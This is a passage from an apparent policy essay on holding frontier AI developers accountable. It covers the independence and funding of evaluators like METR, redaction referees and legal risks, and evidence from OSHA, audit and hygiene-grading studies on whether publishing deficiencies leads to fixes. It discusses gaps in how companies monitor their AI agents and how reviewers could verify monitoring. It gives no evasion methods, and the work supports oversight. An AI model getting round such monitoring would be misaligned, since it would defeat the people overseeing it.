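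The Board's decisions on individual cases bind Meta. For example, Meta restored an anti-scam video by the Taiwanese authorities after the Board overturned its removal. The Board's broader recommendations don't bind the company, but a committee tracks Meta's responses and publishes an assessment. In a transparency report of October 2021, the Board also criticised Facebook, as Meta was then called, for not being fully forthcoming about a programme that gave prominent users' posts special treatment.

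A body that a company creates can publish an unwelcome finding, and money in a trust protects it better than an annual fee would. If the trust holds enough to cover the body's costs for five years, a company that dislikes a report can refuse to add more money but can't stop the next one. This is true only if the company cannot take the money back or rewrite the body's rules.

Meta's Oversight Board would be harder to copy for AI safety. A user whose post Meta has removed knows about it and can complain, and the board's members can look at the post and judge it themselves. If a developer fails to monitor 5% of its AI agents, people outside the company may not know there is a case to bring. A similar board for AI would need technical staff with access to the company's logs. Binding decisions would also cost the company much more, because pausing a training run is far more expensive than restoring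 a video. A company might therefore never grant the power to make binding decisions, or might take it back after the first expensive one.

The author recognises some of these problems and wants AI companies to set up boards that choose their own members, look for dangers in advance and get money from more than one company. These changes would help, but a separate board for each developer still couldn't easily compare developers.

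### The evaluators' conditions

In September 2026 evaluators and researchers set out what they consider the least an embedded evaluator needs, in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The forum is a group of twelve organisations. The letter's rules on money cover three matters:

- AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator.
- The evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with them, which would exclude Accenture.
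- The evaluator should accept no payment or other reward that depends on its findings.

An ordinary fee from the examined company would satisfy all three, but even a fixed fee depends partly on the findings if the company can hire a different evaluator next year. To address this, the signatories separately ask for funding that evaluators can be confident will continue after an unflattering report. They also want each company to have several evaluators, who can tell the public where they disagree and communicate directly with the company's board.

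The forum has a more detailed standard, AEF-1, with a checklist of possible conflicts of interest. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) compares it unfavourably with the rules of scientific journals. The checklist covers staff who work for the examined company or a competitor at the time of the evaluation, but not those who have just left such a job or are about to start one. The journal PNAS counts interests from the previous 48 months.

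Bak-Coleman found that one evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic had been talking to Anthropic about a job. METR correctly answered "No" to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment. METR had disclosed the talks, and Bak-Coleman cites those disclosures, but someone who read only the checklist would have missed them. A simple rule could require evaluators to withdraw from a project as soon as they discuss a job with the company. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors in either direction.

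A different problem arises when a competitor owns a stake in the evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now has a placement at OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds its shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them but would not bar the placement because of them. As Bak-Coleman acknowledges, the public announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. But if a rival did control an evaluator, the company being examined would have reason to fear harsh treatment and the loss of its secrets.

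### METR's money

METR is the best test case for whether refusing fees makes an evaluator independent. It gets most of its money from donations, and says it can't accept any made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. Its donors include foundations, individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute. Its contract with the European AI Office provides a small part of its income.

Companies still give METR free use of their models. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, writes in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that several provide continuing access for research even when METR isn't evaluating anything for them. NPR quotes a disclosure in which METR acknowledges that free computing and work with non-public models give it an incentive to keep relations with the companies "cordial".

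Access to unreleased models is worth more to METR than free computing. The free use of models in the Hugging Face investigation was worth about $400,000, or roughly 0.6% of the $71 million in commitments that METR raised in six months. METR could probably afford to pay for most such use, but it can get access to an unreleased model only from the company that built it. Its money therefore protects it well if it loses a contract, but poorly if a company stops inviting it to examine unreleased models.

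METR also disclosed that it worked from a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and that some people on the project had close personal relationships with such staff. This is hard to avoid in such a small field, though METR could keep people with the closest ties off a particular review.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) also objects to the donors. He describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move among all three. He asks how readers would feel about an environmental watchdog funded by a charity with similar ties to BP and Shell.

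The comparison is fair as far as appearances go, but it is less clear which way these donors would push an evaluator. An investor might want a lenient report, while a donor who fears AI might want an alarming one. METR has also published findings awkward for Anthropic, including the comparison of the company's private and public estimates of how much AI was speeding up its research. That is some evidence against capture, but nobody can know what METR would have written with different donors. If donors disclosed their stakes in AI companies, readers could at least judge the conflict for themselves.

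### Separating payment from choice

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a common fund that would select and pay the assessors. Each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. That spending was $19 billion to $100 billion per company at the time, so each would have contributed roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund, and assessors would have to switch to assessing a different company after a set period.

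By the cost estimates of Brundage and colleagues, even the lower figure could probably pay for both a moderate audit and a high-assurance one.

Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, should bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding. This is the weak point of the proposal, because companies that join voluntarily can also leave, and together they might press for lenient examiners. A compulsory levy would prevent them from leaving. The government could collect it without choosing the examiners, which would also limit political influence.

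Companies can reasonably ask for some say in who examines them. They know which skills the work requires, and they shouldn't have to admit someone with poor security or an interest in a rival. But a company could object to a particular examiner on stated grounds without choosing the examiner itself. English councils already pay auditors that another body normally chooses.

This suggests that who chooses the examiner matters more than who pays. If the company pays a fixed levy and can neither select nor dismiss the examiner, the examiner loses nothing by writing a harsh report. But an examiner funded by a charity still has a reason to soften its criticism if the company decides whom to admit. Until a law or a fund takes that decision away from the company, giving the examiner a fixed term would reduce the problem.

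### Protecting secrets without hiding deficiencies

Companies worry that evaluators will take what they learn to a rival. In October, companies and evaluators discussed two precautions, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express. Company staff could watch embedded teams at work, and an evaluator placed at one company could be barred from working at another at the same time. Both would protect secrets, but an engineer is less likely to admit a mistake in front of a company observer, and an evaluator that serves only one developer depends more on that developer. METR keeps its Anthropic team's work from its other researchers, which seems a better compromise.

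Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to part of the audit team, on the company's premises. If even that is too risky, an AI system might summarise the material for the auditors. But the auditors would then depend on the system's accuracy, and the AI analysts in the Hugging Face investigation made serious mistakes.

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators' privacy and security are as crucial as those of AI companies, but often overlooked. For instance, a company that saw an evaluator's private test questions could train its model to answer them.

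These precautions leave open what the public may read. The signatories of the September letter would allow redactions only through a process with a time limit, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. Those categories are sensible but broad. A description of how a company monitors its agents could fall under intellectual property, security and public safety at once.

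A better rule would separate the deficiency from the details. The body could always publish that a deficiency exists and how grave it is, while withholding whatever would help an attacker or competitor. For the unmonitored agents, it might work like this:

| Part of the finding | Example | When the public can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Some agents ran without monitoring, contrary to the company's public claim | On a fixed date |
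| Gravity | "Serious", on a scale published in advance | On the same date |
| Response | The company has connected the agents, or has not | On the same date |
| Temporary secrets | Which systems lacked monitoring | After the fix is secure |
| Lasting secrets | How the monitor recognises misbehaviour | Never, though a regulator could read it |

The severity scale should rate the deficiency itself. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR rated problems by their effect on the report's conclusion, so a serious fault could receive a mild label if other evidence supported that conclusion.

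Sometimes it is dangerous to reveal even that a deficiency exists. If a body announces that a model's biological safeguards have a serious flaw, attackers learn that the flaw is worth looking for. In such cases the body could postpone publication briefly, up to a firm limit, and give public notice that it has postponed something. Under the rule, readers also have to trust a grade without seeing the evidence, and the company may be unable to defend itself without revealing the secret, so someone else needs to see the full text.

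### A referee for disputed redactions

METR can criticise Anthropic's redactions in public, but readers who can't see the passage have no way to decide between METR and the company.

An independent referee could settle disputes over what the company may remove from the published findings. The company and the reviewer would jointly appoint the referee before the work began, and neither could dismiss them while it was under way. The referee would read the disputed passage in private and decide whether it fell into an agreed category for removal and whether narrower wording would protect the secret. If the company wanted to remove "5% of agents on the research cluster ran without monitoring", the referee might strike out "on the research cluster" and keep the rest.

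The referee should have a deadline, perhaps ten working days. Disputed details should stay out of the report until the referee decides, because nobody can take back a dangerous detail once it is public. But even if the referee is late, the outside body should publish the undisputed text on time, and should state that the deficiency exists and how serious it is. Otherwise a company could delay an embarrassing report past a product launch by contesting 100 sentences.

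The referee would still need technical knowledge, good security and no stake in the outcome, and few people have all three. A retired judge with a technical adviser might be suitable. The referee could also publish how many redactions each company proposed and how many were accepted, which would discourage careless proposals.

### What protects a company from an unfair finding

A wrong finding can drive away a company's customers and frighten the public about a danger that doesn't exist. The risk grows with the number of things a reviewer checks. Suppose a company has 200 safety controls, and 10 are deficient. A reviewer who detects 80% of the deficient controls but wrongly faults 5% of the sound ones would report 8 real deficiencies and 9 or 10 false ones, so more than half of the reported deficiencies would be false.

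Suppose that the reviewer publishes only what a second examiner confirms, and that the second examiner has the same error rates but makes mistakes independently. On average, the report then contains about 6.4 real deficiencies and 0.5 false ones, so 93% of its findings are correct, but it misses 3.6 real deficiencies instead of 2. This tradeoff seems acceptable when the report names a company in public, though a reviewer who finds signs of an immediate danger should tell the regulator without waiting for confirmation.

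A right of reply can partly replace the second examiner, since the company can often show quickly that a finding is mistaken. SecureBio, for example, sends developers its reports before publication so that they can identify confidential business information, but keeps control of the analysis and the writing. Anthropic had more influence over METR's summary of its Claude Opus 5.5 tests. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic could review and edit the text, while METR approved the final version. Publishing the company's objections separately, as the NTSB does with the parties' proposals, would be clearer than letting the company edit the text.

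The evidence should also fit the type of claim. Anyone with a list of the company's agents and a list of those in its monitoring system can check whether 5% are missing. Claims about a model's behaviour are harder to check because, as Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* explains, the same input can produce different outputs. If a safeguard fails in 2% of attempts, 100 attempts have an 87% chance of producing at least one failure. Reporting only that the safeguard failed is unfair to the company, so a reviewer should also give the number of attempts.

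The body will still publish some mistakes. It should correct them as prominently as it published them, keep the old version available, and let someone other than the original reviewer decide contested corrections. If a company later fixes a real deficiency, the body should publish an update rather than a correction, because the original finding was true.

### Lawsuits

A company could also sue for defamation. In the United States, a true statement is not defamatory. A company that is prominent in a public debate would probably also have to prove that the reviewer knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth. In England, a company must first show serious financial loss. The publisher then generally has to prove that a damaging factual claim is true or rely on another defence, such as public interest.

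These rules protect a careful reviewer better in court than when the reviewer is deciding whether to publish. A small nonprofit might drop an accurate finding because it can't afford to defend a lawsuit it would win. Government bodies face less risk, since people generally cannot sue a US federal agency for defamation.

An evaluator inside a company may face a greater risk from a claim that it broke a confidentiality agreement, because truth is generally no defence to such a claim. The Indian Express reports that some existing contracts bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If the contract treats everything non-public as confidential, an evaluator could be liable for publishing an accurate report. A contract that gives a reviewer the right to publish therefore also needs a clause stating that publishing a deficiency under the agreed procedure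 is not a breach.

The signatories of the September letter ask for reasonable protection from retaliatory lawsuits. Brundage and colleagues would protect only auditors who follow established good practice, so careless ones would remain liable. A law could protect reviewers who checked the evidence, gave the company a chance to reply and acted in good faith, but it shouldn't cover anyone who knowingly published something false.

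### Dividing the authority

No candidate has all three of compulsory access, rare expertise, and freedom from both politicians and clients, but one body doesn't need to have them all. A law could guarantee access and the right to publish, and a fund that neither the government nor the companies control could assign the examiners. Nonprofits and licensed auditors could then examine the companies, write the report, and give the regulator the full text.

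The regulator should also be able to publish, so that a captured examiner couldn't suppress a finding alone. If each had a 40% chance of suppressing a serious deficiency that both knew about, and they decided independently, there would be a 16% chance that both suppressed it. If both were under the same pressure, that chance could be close to 40%. METR's public funding therefore matters as well as its ties to companies, because an evaluator that relied heavily on a government's money might withhold a finding when the regulator did.

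The founding member of Meta's Oversight Board also prefers several layers of oversight to a single institution, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has warned against leaving oversight to a handful of entities, according to The Straits Times. More bodies would cost more and might contradict one another, and companies could quote whichever report suited them. These drawbacks are tolerable if each body publishes as much of its evidence as it safely can, because readers can then see why they disagree.

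Passing such a law could take years. Until then, a nonprofit with its own money and a contract like METR's with Anthropic is probably the best available body to hold the authority, because it has the expertise to assess the company and the company can't veto its findings. But Anthropic agreed to those terms voluntarily, and a developer with more to hide can refuse them.

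## What happens after deficiencies are published

Publishing a deficiency doesn't correct it. If an accountability body reports that a developer left 5% of its AI agents unmonitored, somebody still has to make the developer monitor them.

Customers could switch to a competitor, though many probably care more about price and quality than about agents they never see. Investors might worry about lawsuits and future sales. Staff could demand changes or leave, a serious threat where skilled people are scarce. Regulators and courts can act on published findings, as California's Attorney General did in his suit against OpenAI. A competitor with the same deficiency might quietly fix it to avoid being named next. Companies don't announce such fixes, so this effect is easy to overlook, but some of the best evidence concerns it.

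### The wish to avoid being named

In May 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects American workplaces, adopted a fairly uniform rule for naming violators. The regional office would normally send a press release to local newspapers and trade publications if an inspection led to penalties above $40,000 in most regions or $45,000 in the others. The practice continues. OSHA's *News Releases* (2026) for August include one about a Pennsylvania brick manufacturer facing $496,000 in fines for exposing workers to silica.

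Researchers can use the cutoff to estimate the effect of publicity. A workplace fined $41,000 is probably about as safe as one fined $39,000, but it is more likely to appear in the newspaper. OSHA had not announced the cutoff, so employers could hardly aim to stay just below it. Johnson (2017), in *Regulation by Shaming*, examined what inspectors later found at other workplaces in the same sector within 5 km.

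Regional offices applied the rule loosely, so crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only about 26 percentage points. When the fined workplace was above the cutoff, later inspections of its neighbours found 0.45 fewer violations on average. If press releases caused the whole difference, each one prevented about 1.7 violations per inspection (0.45 / 0.26), which is 73% of the average of 2.36 found at neighbours of workplaces just below the cutoff. The improvement lasted for the three years Johnson studied. Inspections triggered by a death or by the hospitalisation of several workers also fell, although such accidents are rare and that estimate is less certain.

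The result held up under some demanding checks. Johnson found no effect at other, arbitrarily chosen penalty amounts, and no improvement at nearby workplaces in other sectors. Neighbours in the same sector also fixed more than the newspaper had described. Violations of rules that the press release had not mentioned fell at least as much as violations of those it had.

Johnson is less sure about the named workplaces themselves. They seemed to improve a lot, but he calls this evidence suggestive because the sample was small. His estimate of how many inspections one press release could replace rose from at least 40 in the draft to 210 in the published version (Johnson, 2020). The draft counted only workplaces within 5 km, and Johnson (2022) later reported improvements up to 50 km away, which probably explains much of the difference.

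In places with strong unions, one press release led to almost four fewer violations per inspection at neighbouring workplaces, but places with weak unions showed no improvement. Johnson concludes that employers were partly trying to avoid costly demands from workers. Few AI researchers belong to unions, but they may have similar bargaining power because a competitor will often hire them. Local newspapers also made the press releases more effective. In the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), Johnson notes that workers at companies such as Google use social media to publicise bad practices, and he considers the effect an open question.

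Johnson's results support publication under a compulsory scheme much better than under a voluntary one, because a factory could not avoid a press release by refusing to let OSHA in. Most outside reviewers of AI companies need permission, so a developer that fears being named can either improve its practice or keep reviewers out.

### Publication can bring in more evidence

Press releases also prompted workers elsewhere to report problems. *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) studied 554 OSHA press releases issued between 2003 and 2023, using all the tips OSHA had received. It compared counties where OSHA had issued a press release with counties in the same state where the penalty for a violation was too low to trigger one. Tips about the same industry rose by about 15% after a press release.

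The absolute numbers were small. Each county and industry had averaged 0.79 tips a month, so a 15% rise over six months came to about 0.7 extra tips per press release, or roughly 400 in total. But the authors estimate that these tips led to about 170 more inspections and 845 more detected violations, and that injury rates fell over the following two years.

The increase occurred only when news outlets covered the press release, and it disappeared after about six months. It was concentrated in states with strong unions and in press releases that mentioned OSHA's whistleblower programme. A body that publishes deficiencies at AI companies could include a similar mention at little cost by ending each report with a note on which officials employees may contact and what legal protection they have. It would probably need to publish more than once a year to sustain the effect.

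Heese and Leonelli found more violations after a press release, while Johnson found fewer. The results are compatible because Johnson counted violations per inspection, whereas Heese and Leonelli counted all the violations that inspectors detected in an area, including those found in inspections prompted by the extra tips. The number of known deficiencies can therefore rise while practice improves. If reviewers of AI companies publish more deficiencies in their second year than in their first, the companies have not necessarily become less safe.

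### Clients and investors

Research on audit firms is harder to interpret. The PCAOB publishes its criticisms of a firm's quality controls only if the firm has failed to act on them in time. If the firm then loses clients, the cause may be the publicity, the weakness that led to that failure, or both. Researchers have no equivalent of OSHA's cutoff to separate the two.

*Disclosure effects of the PCAOB part II reports* (2017) analyzed 158 published sets of criticisms from 2004 to 2012. Among smaller firms, which the PCAOB inspects every three years, the number of published deficiencies affected decisions to deregister. A firm that deregisters can no longer audit listed companies, which may protect investors from a bad auditor but doesn't make the auditor better. An AI developer that leaves a voluntary review gives up much less, because it can still sell its models.

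Clients seem to care about inspection results. In a thesis on the audit industry, Erinc found that clients prefer auditors that do better in PCAOB inspections. *Audit quality following regulatory enforcement* cites several earlier studies in which audit firms lost clients after scandals or disciplinary action.

Investors may react as well. According to *The Association between PCAOB Inspection Reports and Seasoned Equity Offering Discounting*, listed companies with small auditors sold new shares at a larger discount to the market price if the PCAOB had found the auditor deficient. The association was stronger for companies that few analysts followed, so investors had less other information about them. Weak companies may hire weak auditors, so the inspection reports might not have caused all of the extra discount. But if they caused some of it, companies with a criticised auditor had a financial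 reason to look for another.

PCAOB reports contain no overall grade, so clients have to judge for themselves how serious a list of deficiencies is. Restaurant hygiene scores are easier for customers to interpret. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes an experiment in which the review site Yelp displayed San Francisco's scores. Purchase intentions fell by 12% for restaurants with low scores compared with the rest. A prominent warning on the worst restaurants' pages reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received a warning were less likely to receive another.

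A short, standard rating next to the price might influence an AI developer's customers more than a long report. But a bank that has built its software around one model may need months to switch, while a diner can avoid a poorly rated restaurant by eating next door. Customers also have no better alternative if every developer has the same deficiency.

### When better scores do not mean better safety

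Restaurant grades were long the standard example of disclosure that works. Los Angeles County introduced them in January 1998, and restaurants displayed them to customers. In 2003 the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that hygiene scores rose, customers responded to the grades, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%. Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide have since adopted restaurant grading.

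In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader disputed that grading had caused the fall in hospital admissions. They extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and found that one of California's largest salmonella outbreaks had hit the south of the state before grading began. As the outbreak receded, admissions also fell in southern counties that had not changed their grading rules. The original study had compared Los Angeles with all the rest of California, much of which the outbreak had affected less.

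The table shows how admissions changed after January 1998 relative to the rest of Southern California. The figures are changes in logarithms, so −0.19 is a fall of about 17%.

| | Los Angeles | Rest of Southern California | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food-borne illness | −0.19 | −0.19 | 0.00 |
| Other digestive illness | 0.08 | 0.09 | −0.01 |

Other digestive illnesses serve as a check, because restaurant grades shouldn't affect them. Subtracting one difference from the other leaves an effect of almost zero. The original method assumed that both kinds of illness followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, although one was falling and the other rising. That method gives −0.28 for the same two areas, an apparent fall of about 24%.

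Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that the decline is still clear when they compare Los Angeles with central and northern California. They accept that the decline is insignificant against the rest of Southern California, and suggest that grading in Los Angeles may have improved restaurants in neighbouring counties too. Johnson's study shows that such spillovers can happen. But admissions in Los Angeles began falling from their peak in 1994, more than three years before grading began, so the outbreak is the simpler explanation.

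Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on hygiene scores and customers. They also did not show that grading has no health benefit, because hospital admissions for food-borne illness vary so much that a study could easily miss a real improvement. The remaining evidence is that scores rose and customers noticed, which could happen without restaurants becoming much cleaner. The Transparency Policy Project notes some evidence that inspectors became more lenient over time, and cites Ho's research on grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York.

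Hospital report cards had a worse side effect in New York and Pennsylvania, which published the results of heart bypass surgery for individual hospitals and surgeons. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) studied the effects using national records of elderly patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme. According to a University of Bristol summary of the paper, hospitals performed fewer bypass operations on severely ill patients and gave them less effective treatments that the report cards did not cover.

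A hospital can lower its published death rate by turning away its sickest patients. Suppose it operates on 80 moderately ill patients, of whom 2% die, and 20 severely ill ones, of whom 15% die. Its overall death rate is 4.6%. If it stops operating on the severely ill, its published rate drops to 2%, although its surgeons are no better. If 25% of the patients it turned away die under a weaker treatment, total deaths rise from 4.6 to 6.6. Report cards can adjust for how ill patients are, but doctors may know things about a patient that the adjustment leaves out.

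Publication also improved the matching of patients with hospitals. On balance, though, Dranove and colleagues found higher spending and worse health, especially among sicker patients. They limit this conclusion to the short run, so hospitals and patients may have adapted later.

An AI developer could improve its figures in similar ways. A company that reports monitoring 95% of its agents could start monitoring the rest, but it could also stop calling them agents or move their work to a contractor. Reviewers can make this harder by defining "agent" before the first measurement and reporting any later change to the definition.

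Incident counts are even easier to distort, because a company can lower them by looking less carefully. If one company has 100 incidents and detects 80, while another has 50 and detects 10, the published totals make the second look eight times safer. It actually has half as many incidents, and it misses four in five of them. Reviewers could instead stage harmless test incidents and publish the share that each company catches, which a company can't raise by keeping worse records.

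California used OpenAI's own incident reports against it, and even a good measure won't stop companies from sharing less after that. A rule that makes concealing an incident much worse for a company than reporting it would reduce that danger.

### Companies named in an AI audit

The best-known before-and-after study in AI concerns software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit that named IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, maker of Face++. All three companies' software made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on newer versions of that software and added two companies not named in the first audit.

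| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies improved substantially, and the two newcomers did worse than any of them. We would expect this result if public criticism had pushed the named companies to act. But nobody had measured the newcomers before, so they may have been improving too. The named companies also knew which test the researchers would use and could have tuned their software to it. The study is strong evidence that the products changed on that test, but weaker evidence of how much publication contributed.

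Later work in AI mostly measures disclosure. The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers on how much they reveal about their models. The average rose from 37 out of 100 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025, when the index used different criteria and covered a different group of companies. Public scoring may have encouraged the early rise, but it evidently didn't guarantee lasting openness. A company could also raise its score by describing poor practice in more detail.

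### From products to practice inside a company

Raji and Buolamwini could repeat their test because the software was on sale. A researcher can't check this way whether a developer has connected its unmonitored agents to a monitoring system. Studies of products are therefore most informative about published flaws in released models, such as a safeguard that anyone can defeat with a particular prompt.

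OSHA's inspections are a closer comparison for safety practice inside a company, because inspectors could enter workplaces and return later. But Johnson's study covered 21,589 inspections in 989 groups of neighbouring workplaces, and there are too few frontier developers for a similar study. They also watch one another so closely that a report on one might affect them all, which would leave no unaffected group for comparison.

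No comparable study of internal safety practice at AI companies seems to exist yet. The individual cases are encouraging but limited. OpenAI changed its restrictive agreements with departing staff after press coverage, and Anthropic revised risk reports after METR objected. Both companies changed documents, which is easier than changing how they train or monitor models.

METR could begin to fill this gap by repeating its Frontier Risk Report. It has a private report on each of four companies from early 2026, which could serve as a baseline. If it applied the same definitions, it could report how many of the earlier problems remained. It would need the companies' permission to publish this, and would have to drop its reluctance to compare them.

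### Claimed and verified remedies

After a critical report, a company will often announce that it has fixed the problem. IBM did so after the first facial-analysis audit, reporting an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own photographs. Raji and Buolamwini later measured 17.0% on theirs. The tests differed, so IBM's figure wasn't necessarily wrong, but anyone who relied on it would have thought the remaining problem much smaller than the independent test suggested.

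A published report could give each remedy a status according to the evidence behind it. For the unmonitored agents, the statuses might be:

| Status | Evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Promised | The company says it will connect the agents | It may not do so |
| Claimed | The company says it has connected them | Some may still be missing |
| Checked | A reviewer compares the agents that ran with those in the monitoring system | Alerts may not reach anyone |
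| Tested | A reviewer stages misbehaviour and sees whether staff respond | Monitoring may lapse later |
| Rechecked | A reviewer repeats the comparison and the test months later | Newer systems may have new gaps |

By this standard, OpenAI's repairs to its monitoring were only "claimed" when METR and Redwood Research published their summary, because neither organisation had verified them. If a company told its regulator in writing that it had corrected a problem, that correction would also be only "claimed".

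Checking a remedy can take more work than finding the original fault. One unmonitored agent is enough to show that a company doesn't monitor all its agents, but confirming that the company has fixed the problem requires checking many. To be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of agents are unmonitored, a reviewer would need to check roughly 300 at random and find that all of them are monitored (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). The sample should come from records that the monitoring team doesn't control, because that team might overlook the same agents again.

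The reviewer also has an obligation to check fixes promptly. A company that has fixed a problem shouldn't have to wait a year for confirmation, especially if customers treat the status "claimed" as a sign of evasion. The reviewer could promise to check within 30 days of a request. If the company then refuses access, the status should stay at "claimed", with a note that the company declined the check.
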